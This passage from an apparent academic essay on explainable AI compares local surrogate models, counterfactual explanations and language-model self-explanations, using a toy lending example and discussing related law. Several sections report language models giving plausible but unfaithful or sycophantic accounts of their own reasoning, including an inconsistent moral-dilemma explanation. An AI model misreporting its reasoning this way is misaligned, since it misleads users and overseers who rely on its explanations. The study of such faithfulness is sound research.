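Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering the applicant's question with an altered version of her record. Their explanations identify the feature values that led to the model's score and give other values that would have changed the score if everything else had stayed the same. In one of their examples, an applicant learns that the lender refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000.

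There are usually many such inputs, so they look for one close to the original. If y′ is the desired score and d measures distance, they solve

min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises x′ for missing the desired score, and the second penalises it for being far from x. The method starts with some value of λ, finds the best x′, and repeats with a larger λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It runs this search from several random starting points because the search can get stuck. It can use the same optimisers that train neural networks, with the model's weights held fixed and the input allowed to change.

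For d, they suggest adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. The distance function also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate.

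In the product model, both features have a MAD of 0.5. With λ = 50, the best x′ for our applicant is (0.594, 0.8), which scores 0.475, because moving closer to 0.5 would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the first term. With λ = 1,000, the best x′ is (0.623, 0.8), which scores 0.499. As λ grows, x′ approaches (0.625, 0.8), where the score is exactly 0.5. A lender that stopped increasing λ too early would therefore recommend a change that still led to a refusal.

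The choice of distance also determines how many features change. Straight-line distance gives the point from the discussion of ABLE, about (0.58, 0.86), where the applicant has to raise both features. With the MAD distance, she has to change only x1.

### Why a counterfactual is not a surrogate

A surrogate is a function that returns a score for any applicant. The counterfactual (0.625, 0.8) is a single input, and the recommended change, (0.125, 0), is the difference between two inputs. Neither returns a score for an applicant at (0.6, 0.9), so the lender has nothing to compare with the model's score of 0.54. Fidelity error is therefore undefined for a counterfactual, and a counterfactual cannot belong to G.

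The counterfactual can still be wrong, but the lender can check it with one query. It is correct if f(0.625, 0.8) is at least 0.5. The lender does not have to choose a neighbourhood or average over it.

A counterfactual predicts decisions for other inputs only if it is also claimed to be the nearest one. If no closer input leads to approval, the lender must refuse everyone who is closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. Räz notes that a question about the nearest change is therefore also a question about the region around x. In the product model, the lender refuses everyone whose features differ from our applicant's by less than 0.125 in total. This claim covers decisions but not scores, and it holds only if the search found the nearest point.

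Several counterfactuals together can come close to a surrogate. The applicant could reach 0.5 by raising x1 to 0.625 or by raising x2 to 1.0. With her original score, this gives three points, and only one linear function passes through all of them:

g(x1, x2) = 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4

This is the local surrogate from the earlier sections. The applicant could recover it from the two counterfactuals, but only by assuming that f is roughly linear near her record. She cannot confirm this from the counterfactuals, and if f curves between her record and the threshold, the weights she works out could be quite different from those of the best local surrogate.

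### Contrastive sets in formal logic

Researchers who define explanations by logic also use the word "contrastive", but for sets of features. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines a local contrastive explanation of an input x as a set A of features such that changing only features in A can change the decision. For our applicant, {x1} and {x2} are both contrastive explanations. She learns less from them than from the counterfactuals, because they don't include the value she would have to reach or even the direction of the change.

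A contrastive set also does not guarantee a different decision. Changing x1 can lead to approval, but with an x2 of 0.8, the lender would still refuse her at any x1 below 0.625. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger kind of explanation to provide that guarantee. We can translate their example, which has three yes-or-no features, into a lending rule. The lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or has both a steady job and savings. An applicant has a steady job but no savings or guarantor.

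The contrastive sets are {savings} and {guarantor}. Ignatiev and colleagues' conjunctive counterfactuals also specify what must stay the same. If the applicant had savings, the lender would be certain to approve her as long as she kept her job. If she had a guarantor, it would approve her whatever happened to her job and savings. Each statement covers every input that meets its conditions, so it is closer to a surrogate than a single counterfactual point is, but it provides no output for other inputs.

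In the tradition of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in all the closest worlds where its condition holds. Ignatiev and colleagues translate this into a list of all the nearest inputs with a different decision, where nearest means that the fewest features change. For the applicant with a job, the list reduces to "savings or a guarantor". For the product model, the list is infinite, because it includes every x1 from 0.625 to 1 as well as an x2 of 1. Intervals can describe this list briefly, but that may not be possible for a more complicated model.

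Conjunctive counterfactuals avoid listing all the nearest inputs. In experiments with tree ensembles and neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues found them practical to compute, and they generally required no more changes than the points found by popular counterfactual methods. The guarantee is less useful when continuous features are held at exact values. For example, "x1 is 0.625 and x2 stays at 0.8" covers only one point in the product model.

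### Does a surrogate already contain the contrast?

Someone defending the surrogate definition could reply that counterfactuals add nothing to a surrogate, because anyone who has the surrogate can derive them from it. Räz similarly argues that a complete description of f entails the answer to every counterfactual question, which would make separate counterfactuals superfluous. But a surrogate g only approximates f, so whether the reply works depends on how accurate g is where the decision changes.

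We test this in the table with our applicant's surrogate. For each altered input, either the surrogate's output reaches the threshold of 0.5 or the model approves the applicant.

| Change to the applicant's record | New features | Surrogate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x1 only | (0.625, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raise x2 only | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raise x1 while x2 falls | (0.75, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
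| Lower both far below zero | (−0.8, −0.7) | −1.39 | 0.56 |

The surrogate's error is the product of the changes in x1 and x2, so the surrogate gives the exact threshold when only one feature changes. If x1 rises by 0.25 and x2 falls by 0.2, the surrogate wrongly predicts approval.

No other linear surrogate could get all of these decisions right. The lender approves applicants at (−0.8, −0.7) and (0.604, 0.92), both of whom score 0.56, but refuses our applicant, who lies on the straight line between them. Any linear function that gives both of them at least 0.5 must also give her at least 0.5.

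Counterfactuals do not have this limitation, because the lender can check each one separately against f. A list of them could include both (0.625, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.7) without fitting them into one function. The second would be odd advice for our applicant, but it would reveal something strange about the model that neither the surrogate nor the nearest counterfactual shows.

The surrogate does worse when approval is further away. For an applicant at (0.1, 0.2), whose score is 0.02, the best local surrogate is 0.2·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 0.02. Its highest possible output is 0.28, so she would conclude that nobody can get a loan. But the lender would approve her if her features were 0.7 and 0.72.

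Wachter and colleagues found the same problem with a curved function of one variable. They fitted straight lines to it over ranges of different widths around the same point, and asked where the score would fall to −10. The line fitted most closely around the point predicted −10 at x = −2.5, where the actual score is 91.5. Two lines fitted over wider ranges were flat at 0, which suggests that no other score is possible. Another line predicted −10 near x = 0.9, a local maximum of the function. A direct search found the correct answer, x = 2.15. They add that someone who wants to know how the function behaves near the original point would learn little from this answer.

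The reply is stronger for models that choose among several classes. If one linear surrogate approximates the score for "dentist" and another the score for "surgeon", subtracting the second from the first gives a linear surrogate for the difference between the scores. Its weights show which words favour dentist over surgeon. This contrast therefore does not require a new kind of explanation.

Jacovi and colleagues use the same subtraction inside a neural network. The last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of internal features. Subtracting one class's weights from another's gives the only direction that affects the choice between them, and the method discards everything else. They tested it on a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral class). Researchers already knew that such networks tend to answer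 "entailment" when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first.

Removing the information about shared words from the network lowered the probability of entailment relative to the foil by 0.433 when the foil was neutral, but by only 0.006 when it was contradiction. The network therefore used shared words to choose entailment over neutral, but hardly at all to choose it over contradiction. An explanation that only listed shared words as important for entailment would not show this difference.

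The contrast may be hard to find even when the surrogate is accurate and readable. Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding a small contrastive set can be much harder for rule sets and rule lists than for single decision trees, although all three are standard candidates for G. For rule sets and lists, an efficient general method is unlikely to exist even when the explanation is short.

### Counterfactuals drawn from surrogates

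Some methods fit a surrogate and then use it to find counterfactuals. LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines inputs, to generate neighbours of x, some with the same decision as x and some with a different one. It then fits a decision tree to these neighbours. The path that x takes through the tree gives a rule for the decision. The counterfactual rules come from the paths to the opposite decision that have the fewest conditions x does not meet. Guidotti and colleagues reported that LORE imitated the black box more accurately than existing methods.

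However, a rule from the tree describes the tree and may be false of f. Suppose LORE's tree approved anyone with an x1 above 0.62 and an x2 above 0.7. Our applicant already meets the second condition, so she would conclude that she has to raise x1 above 0.62. But the rule also covers someone at (0.63, 0.72), whom the lender refuses with a score of 0.45. Ignatiev and colleagues criticize methods that extract regions from a local surrogate because these methods offer no guarantee about the classifier itself.

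CLEAR (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) checks the surrogate against real counterfactuals. It queries f to find how far each feature has to change, by itself, to reverse the decision. It then fits a regression around x and compares these changes with the ones the regression predicts. Our applicant's local surrogate matches the real counterfactuals exactly, at x1 = 0.625 and x2 = 1.0. The surrogate fitted to everyone with two positive features, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25, gives x1 = 0.7, which is 0.075 too high.

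White and d'Avila Garcez reported that CLEAR's regressions were considerably more faithful than LIME's by this measure. This is not surprising, because CLEAR also uses the counterfactuals to improve its regressions, while LIME never searches for the decision boundary. The measure is useful for any surrogate because it gives the error in the units of the feature that the applicant would have to change, which she can understand more easily than an average squared difference.

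### Too many counterfactuals, and impossible ones

Every point on the curve x1·x2 = 0.5 between (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) would get our applicant exactly to the threshold. A lender that reports only one of these points has chosen for her which feature to improve. If that point required a higher x1, and x1 were the age of her oldest account, she could only wait, even though she might be able to raise x2. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals that take into account what the person can change. But each additional one makes the explanation longer, which reduces the main advantage of having a foil.

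The nearest counterfactual can also be impossible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, law school entrance exam score and race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for the nearest counterfactual that would give each student an average predicted grade. At first the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0, so they restricted race to 0 and 1. The table shows the results for one student under three measures of distance.

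| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The unscaled distance gives a grade average of 5.3, far outside the normal range, because grade averages vary much less than exam scores and a two-point change counts as small. The other two distances give sensible grades, but still require the student to be white. This is useless as advice but valuable as evidence about the model, because it shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual with race unchanged does not show that race made no difference.

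Images pose a more serious difficulty. Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers also search for the smallest change that alters the label, and they often find changes that people can barely see. The altered image is extremely close to the original but would not occur naturally, and comparing the two explains nothing to a human viewer. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close, and that counterfactuals need more research before anyone can rely on them for data like images.

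Features that are easy to understand can also depend on each other. An applicant who changes careers to earn more may shorten her time in her current job, as in the row of the earlier table where x1 rises and x2 falls. The lender can calculate the effect of several changes at once, but it has to know which changes go together. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such causal relationships because an accurate causal model would be very difficult to build and explain. Without one, a counterfactual reliably shows which data the lender's decision depended on, but it is a less reliable plan for getting approval.

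The lender may also have replaced its model by the time the applicant applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated conditions within a set period. A surrogate would be a poor basis for such a promise unless the lender checked each case against f, because the lender would be bound by the surrogate's mistakes.

### What the law asks for

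Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. They proposed that companies give counterfactuals anyway, partly because these reveal much less about a model than its internal logic would. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since interpreted the regulation more broadly. In February 2025, it ruled in the Austrian telephone contract case (C-203/22) that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

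The Court suggested that a company could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. The lender could follow this suggestion by telling our applicant that an x1 of 0.625 or an x2 of 1.0 would have led to approval. It could also send her the surrogate's weights, which describe how far each change would move her score, but they would be wrong about some combinations of changes. The ruling requires neither form, and Regulation B in the United States requires only the principal reasons.

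Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people who are seriously affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including systems that assess creditworthiness. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals or surrogates, and it sets no standard of accuracy for the explanation.

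Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on monitoring and market surveillance, not the chapter containing those duties, so its original date may still formally apply. In practice, an applicant may find Article 86 hard to use before December 2027, because it depends on the lender's system counting as high-risk.

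## Explanations in words

A lender that must give reasons for a refusal will usually give them in words. The words can come from a separate system that writes a justification of the model's output, from a language model explaining its own answer, or from someone who puts a surrogate's weights into sentences. An applicant may not be able to tell which she has received, although they differ greatly in how closely they depend on f.

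### Text from a separate system

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata et al., 2016) describes a system that justifies the output of a classifier for 200 species of bird. A second network takes the classifier's image features and predicted species and writes a sentence about the bird. For a western grebe, the sentence might mention the red eye that distinguishes it from a Laysan albatross.

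They trained this network on descriptions people had written of the photographs. They also rewarded it when another classifier, which received only the sentence, gave a high probability to the correct species. This favours sentences that mention distinguishing marks. But neither part of the training compares a sentence with how the bird classifier's output changes when the photograph changes. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how a model arrives at its output, from justification, which explains why the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because they thought it might be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

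Two experienced bird watchers ranked five versions of the sentence for each of 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, at 2.78, and the others ranged from 2.92 to 3.22. In another test, the network received a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a more colourful species, and its sentence mentioned colours that were not in the photograph. If the classifier mistook a swallow for a bunting, the text would tend to support the mistake. A lender's system built in this way would learn the reasons people usually give for refusals, regardless of what had lowered this applicant's score.

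Lipton raises the same concern about a system in which one model chooses actions and another learns to reproduce explanations given by human players. The second model's explanations may not describe the first model's decisions, "however plausible they appear". *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a check to generated text by scoring how well each phrase matches the image. This should catch colours that are not in the image, but it compares the text with the photograph, not with the classifier, so it could approve a mention of a bird's red eye even if the classifier ignored the eye.

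### A language model explaining its own answer

A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own answer. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which is known as a chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection. It argues that language models may give coherent but misleading reasons because they are biased, tend to agree with users, or tend to make things up. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. LIME can query a credit model 5,000 times without changing it, but a request for an explanation is part of a language model's input. The model may therefore answer differently when asked to explain itself, and its explanation would then describe behaviour that users who ask only for an answer never see.

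### Surrogate weights in sentences

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) uses a language model to describe the results of LIME and SHAP. One of the models it explains detects faults in a power system from six current and voltage readings. For each explanation, the language model receives a fixed prompt with the prediction, the most influential features, the direction of each feature's effect, and scores for fidelity and stability. The prompt also contains instructions to write roughly five bullet points, including one on possible biases. Attributions alone rarely show whether a model is biased, so the language model has to add content of its own to that bullet point.

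The reported SHAP scores for the fault detector are 1.00 for fidelity and 0.998 for stability, but both measure the attributions, not the sentences. The fidelity score is also weaker evidence than it appears. It is a rescaled point error that compares f(x) with the average output plus the sum of the attributions, only at x. The constant surrogate, which returns f(x) everywhere, would therefore also score 1.00.

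### Why a sentence is usually not a surrogate

Suppose the lender tells our applicant, "Your x1 was too low." This sentence doesn't give a score at (0.6, 0.9) to compare with the model's 0.54. Its fidelity error is undefined until someone decides what it implies for other inputs, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

One reader might take the sentence to mean that the score rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to x1, and that x2 makes no difference. Starting from the applicant's score of 0.4, this reader gets the surrogate 0.8·x1, which has a fidelity error of 0.0026 when the noise is 0.1. Another reader of the same sentence might assume a rise of 0.2 for the same change in x1. The error is then 0.0170, nearly twice that of the constant surrogate.

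Some sentences do determine an output. "You scored 0.4, and each 0.1 added to x1 adds 0.08 while each 0.1 added to x2 adds 0.05" is the applicant's local surrogate written in words, and it has the same fidelity error of 0.0001. If a language model shortened this to "x1 mattered most, followed by x2", the applicant could no longer recover the weights. The definition therefore excludes text that does not determine an output, whether or not it contains numbers.

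### What the definition loses by excluding words

A sentence can be exactly true of f without determining its outputs. In the product model, for example, increasing either feature raises the score when the other is positive and lowers it when the other is negative. This holds for every applicant, including those far from ours.

No linear surrogate can express an effect of x1 that depends on x2, because a single weight on x1 implies the same effect for everyone. Additive models have the same problem, because the curve for x1 is the same whatever x2 is.

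A defender of the definition could reply that the problem is the choice of G. A small decision tree can split on the sign of each feature and return 0.25 if the signs agree and −0.25 if they differ. Its fidelity error over the population is 0.049, compared with 0.111 for the best linear surrogate, the constant 0. But the tree's output is constant for each combination of signs, so it implies that our applicant would gain nothing by raising x1 from 0.5 to 0.6. If G also contained products, the surrogate could be x1·x2 itself, which matches the model exactly.

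That reply works when someone knows which kind of function to add to G. A lender may be able to show that more debt always lowers the score of low-income applicants, but have no short formula for how much. A surrogate has to return a number for every input, so it cannot leave the amount unspecified.

The sentence about the product model is also informative in Günther and colleagues' sense. If two applicants have only positive features and one is higher on both, the sentence rules out every function that gives that applicant the lower score. The remaining functions cannot fit every pattern of random labels, even if the reader began by thinking that f could be any differentiable function. The exact slopes at x, 0.8 and 0.5, were not informative to such a reader in this sense.

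The sentence is less useful for planning. It is also true of a model that returns half the product, so the applicant cannot use it to work out that she needs an x1 of 0.625.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Perhaps a written explanation can serve as a surrogate once someone reads it. The reader can use it to guess what the model would do with other inputs, and those guesses form a function that we can compare with f. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test for language models, which they call counterfactual simulatability.

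The test starts with a question, the model's answer and its explanation. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. Other language models then write related questions that the explanation might help to answer, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

People next infer the model's answer to each new question. They may use common sense, but they have to follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and ask whether it logically implies an answer. If it doesn't, they mark the question as impossible to predict. In symbols, each reader has a function

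h: X → O ∪ {⊥}

where O is the set of possible answers and ⊥ means "cannot tell". The researchers discard the questions marked ⊥ and put the rest to the model. Precision is the share of these on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer. For pork belly, a reader would predict "yes", but GPT-4 answered "no". A separate measure, generality, is higher when the predictable questions differ more from each other.

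On yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models justify the wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

If we code the answers as 0 and 1, the average squared error is the share of wrong predictions, so a precision of 83.9% corresponds to an error of 0.161. This differs from a fidelity error in two ways. It covers only the questions for which people could predict an answer, about 59% of those generated. The questions also depend on the explanation, whereas a fidelity error compares every surrogate with f on the same neighbourhood. An explanation can get a high precision here by applying to very few questions.

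### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

A precision of 84% doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the reader might have guessed just as well without it. Later studies therefore collect predictions both with and without the explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested whether explanations written by GPT-4 helped 28 people predict a model's answers. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They then saw the explanation and predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

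Language models that took the participants' place gained much more from the explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of the weaker model's gain may come from guessing more often, since it could decline to predict and was right on only 40.5% of one type of question before it saw explanations. The models' yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so they were also poor stand-ins for people.

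Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test without human readers. They gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of cases from seven datasets. The models predicted, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The researchers paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without that model's explanation of its first answer.

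Accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model explained. Because a reader who is already right 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest one possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This came to between 11% and 36.5%. The formula is 1 minus the ratio of the error with the explanation to the error without it. It has the same form as R², but its baseline is the reader's own guesses rather than the average output. The researchers liken a self-explanation to the interpretable models that LIME fits, and point out that text can also describe non-linear patterns.

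The normalised gain varied by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Randomness in the answers also limits any explanation. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%, while the actual figure was 35.6%. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against judging faithfulness from a single run. One remedy is to let f be the probability of an answer, as ContextCite does, because the probability stays the same when the answer varies.

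### What the score measures

How much an explanation improves prediction depends on the reader as well as the text. If an engineer already knows that the lender multiplies the two features, she predicts every score correctly without an explanation. Reading one can't improve her accuracy, and her normalised gain would be undefined (0 divided by 0). The same explanation could help our applicant a great deal.

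The text may also help by giving information about the task. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If a self-explanation contains information that only the explained model has, the replacement should help less. The replacements helped only slightly less. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the five families, the replacements kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. The researchers regard the remaining difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

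In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026), who also ran the study with 28 people, compared self-explanations with text made from attributions. Three small language models answered questions about a passage. An attribution method found the parts of the passage that most influenced each answer, and the researchers either inserted these parts into a fixed sentence or had another language model rewrite them fluently. The language model GPT-5 mini then predicted the answers to 1,204 follow-up questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

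| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential words, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The fluent rewrites added little, even though the language model that wrote them had the same evidence as the templates. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of the benefit was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task. In the earlier study with general-knowledge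 questions, reasoning written before the answer helped no more than an explanation written afterwards, so the advantage may depend on having a passage to reason about.

None of this is a problem under the surrogate definition, which does not require g to come from f. LIME is itself an outside explainer. If a rival model's explanation lets people predict f, it serves as a surrogate. Neither the text nor LIME's weights necessarily describe how f reached its answer.

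A more serious problem for the reply is that the surrogate we compare with f is the reader together with the text. If the reader is a language model, this surrogate is another black box and does not belong in G. If the reader is human, a person can at least apply the surrogate, but it varies between readers and gives no output when the reader cannot predict f's output.

### Text that persuades without being faithful

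The best reason to exclude text from the definition is that people may believe a written explanation whether or not it fits the model. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate explanations for plausibility, meaning factual correctness and coherence. These ratings correlated with precision at only 0.012, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Training a language model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make its behaviour more predictable.

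The study with 28 people supports the same conclusion, since confidence rose far more than accuracy. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would classify police work as dangerous.

People also give plausible reasons that hide the real ones. Lipton cites evidence that admissions decisions attributed to leadership or originality often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and warns that algorithms designed to satisfy readers could do the same. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of this in their income predictions and found that self-explanations were more often misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the models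 had trouble describing the features that mattered to the task, rather than hiding a social bias. However, the test gave the models no obvious incentive to conceal anything, and the researchers leave open what would happen if it did.

This objection rests on Herman's distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations, but her definition of an explanation includes a "text description" if it approximates the more complex model. A surrogate cut down to a few features also counts as persuasive, so persuasion is not limited to words.

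With a surrogate, however, the lender can measure how much fidelity it gives up. Herman suggests adding a term to the objective for the squared difference between what the user expects and what the explanation predicts, weighted by how much the user trusts her own judgement. Nobody can calculate that term for a verbal explanation such as "your x1 was too low", and however much a lender softened or slanted the sentence, there would be no error measure to show the change.

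This is a good argument against accepting text that nobody has tested, but it is weaker against text that makes a definite claim. A lender can test the sentence about the product model by drawing applicants at random, changing one feature at a time and checking whether each score moves in the stated direction, which it always will. Mayne and colleagues describe a self-explanation that failed a similar test. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

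In their experiment, about 6% to 15% of self-explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. An applicant who received one of these could not tell from the text that it was misleading, even if the same model's explanations were helpful on average.

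## Whether a surrogate explains, and what a wider definition needs

A lender can measure a surrogate's error, which it usually cannot do for a written explanation. Some critics still deny that a surrogate explains anything, however small its error. Others accept that surrogates explain but object that the surrogate definition excludes too many other explanations.

### Outputs and reasons

The argument that surrogates do not explain has three premises:

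1. An explanation of an output has to give the reasons why the model produced it.
2. A surrogate only has to match the model's outputs.
3. Models that work in different ways can have the same outputs.

The conclusion is that a surrogate can match a model perfectly without giving the reasons for any of its outputs.

Rudin objects on similar grounds to explaining one model with another. She argues that such explanations are often unreliable and can mislead, whereas an interpretable model provides its own explanation, faithful to what the model computes. IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, which quotes her, adds that an explanation model may use different parameters from the black box even when their results are exactly the same.

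The product model shows how this can happen, because there is more than one way to compute a product:

x1·x2 = [(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²] / 4

Suppose the lender's program uses the right-hand side. For our applicant, it adds the features to get 1.3 and subtracts them to get −0.3. It squares these to get 1.69 and 0.09, then subtracts the second square from the first and divides by 4 to get 0.40. A surrogate that multiplied x1 by x2 would have no fidelity error for any applicant, but it would not describe these steps.

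Whether that matters depends on what we mean by reasons. Sokol and Flach (2021) describe a distinction between functional and structural understanding in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*. Someone with a functional understanding of a lamp knows that flipping the switch turns it on, while someone with a structural understanding also knows that the switch closes a circuit and the current heats the filament. An applicant who asks what would happen if she raised x1 needs only functional understanding, and the surrogate gives her the right answer. An engineer repairing the program needs to know the steps. If a fault set the squared difference to 0, the program would return 0.4225 for our applicant, and nobody could predict that from the formula x1·x2.

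The argument therefore shows that a close match does not guarantee structural understanding. A surrogate can still give reasons for an output, because the features the output depends on are also reasons for it.

Conversely, a complete record of a model's steps can include steps that are not reasons. Suppose a decision tree checks whether an applicant has a steady job, then whether she has savings, and approves only people with both. An applicant with a job but no savings follows the path "job, no savings, refused". That path is exactly what the model computed, but her job is not part of the reason she was refused. *No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need explaining, and points out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model.

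Rudin also argues, as reported in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, that an explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. This argument holds for global surrogates but not for local ones. Many neural networks consist of units whose output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, so a linear surrogate can match it perfectly around one applicant, while the lender still needs the network for everyone else.

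Rudin also says, in a remark IAPA quotes, that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. An applicant who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has good reason to distrust them all. But the lender can measure each surrogate's error and can test the black box on past loans without using explanations.

### Surrogates as idealised models

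Some philosophers reply that a surrogate can give people understanding even though it works differently from f and sometimes gets the output wrong. Successful scientific models have the same two faults. Scientists call a deliberate falsehood in a model an idealisation, and a standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The ideal gas law treats the molecules as if they did not interact. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for their interaction and their size. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure only 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation does. In a one-litre container, the difference is 11%. A student who knows only the ideal gas law still understands why heating a sealed container raises the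 pressure.

The applicant's surrogate, 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4, has a similar fault. It omits the interaction between the two features, which has little effect near her record but a large effect further away.

Idealisations make a model easier to use and also show what can be ignored. The gas law sets the effect of molecular interaction to zero, and its users can learn from this that they can ignore the interaction in ordinary conditions. Similarly, an applicant can learn from a weight of zero in a surrogate that a feature makes no important difference near her record.

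Scientists also leave out factors that do matter, to isolate one pattern. Vampire bats feed other bats that have failed to find blood. One model explains how this could have evolved by treating the bats as players in a repeated game, in which those that share do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Both assumptions are false, but they remove chance effects that would make the benefit of sharing harder to see. LIME similarly covers small changes and leaves out large ones, which are usually less useful to someone planning her next application.

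This is a good defence only of surrogates that predict f well where the reader will use them and leave out only what is unimportant there. Simplicity is not enough, because the constant surrogate is simpler than any other and explains nothing. At some kernel widths, LIME mistakenly gives zero weight to a feature that matters, so the omission is an error rather than an idealisation.

The reader also has to be able to use the surrogate and know where it stops working. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but an applicant who receives only a surrogate's weights does not know when the surrogate fails.

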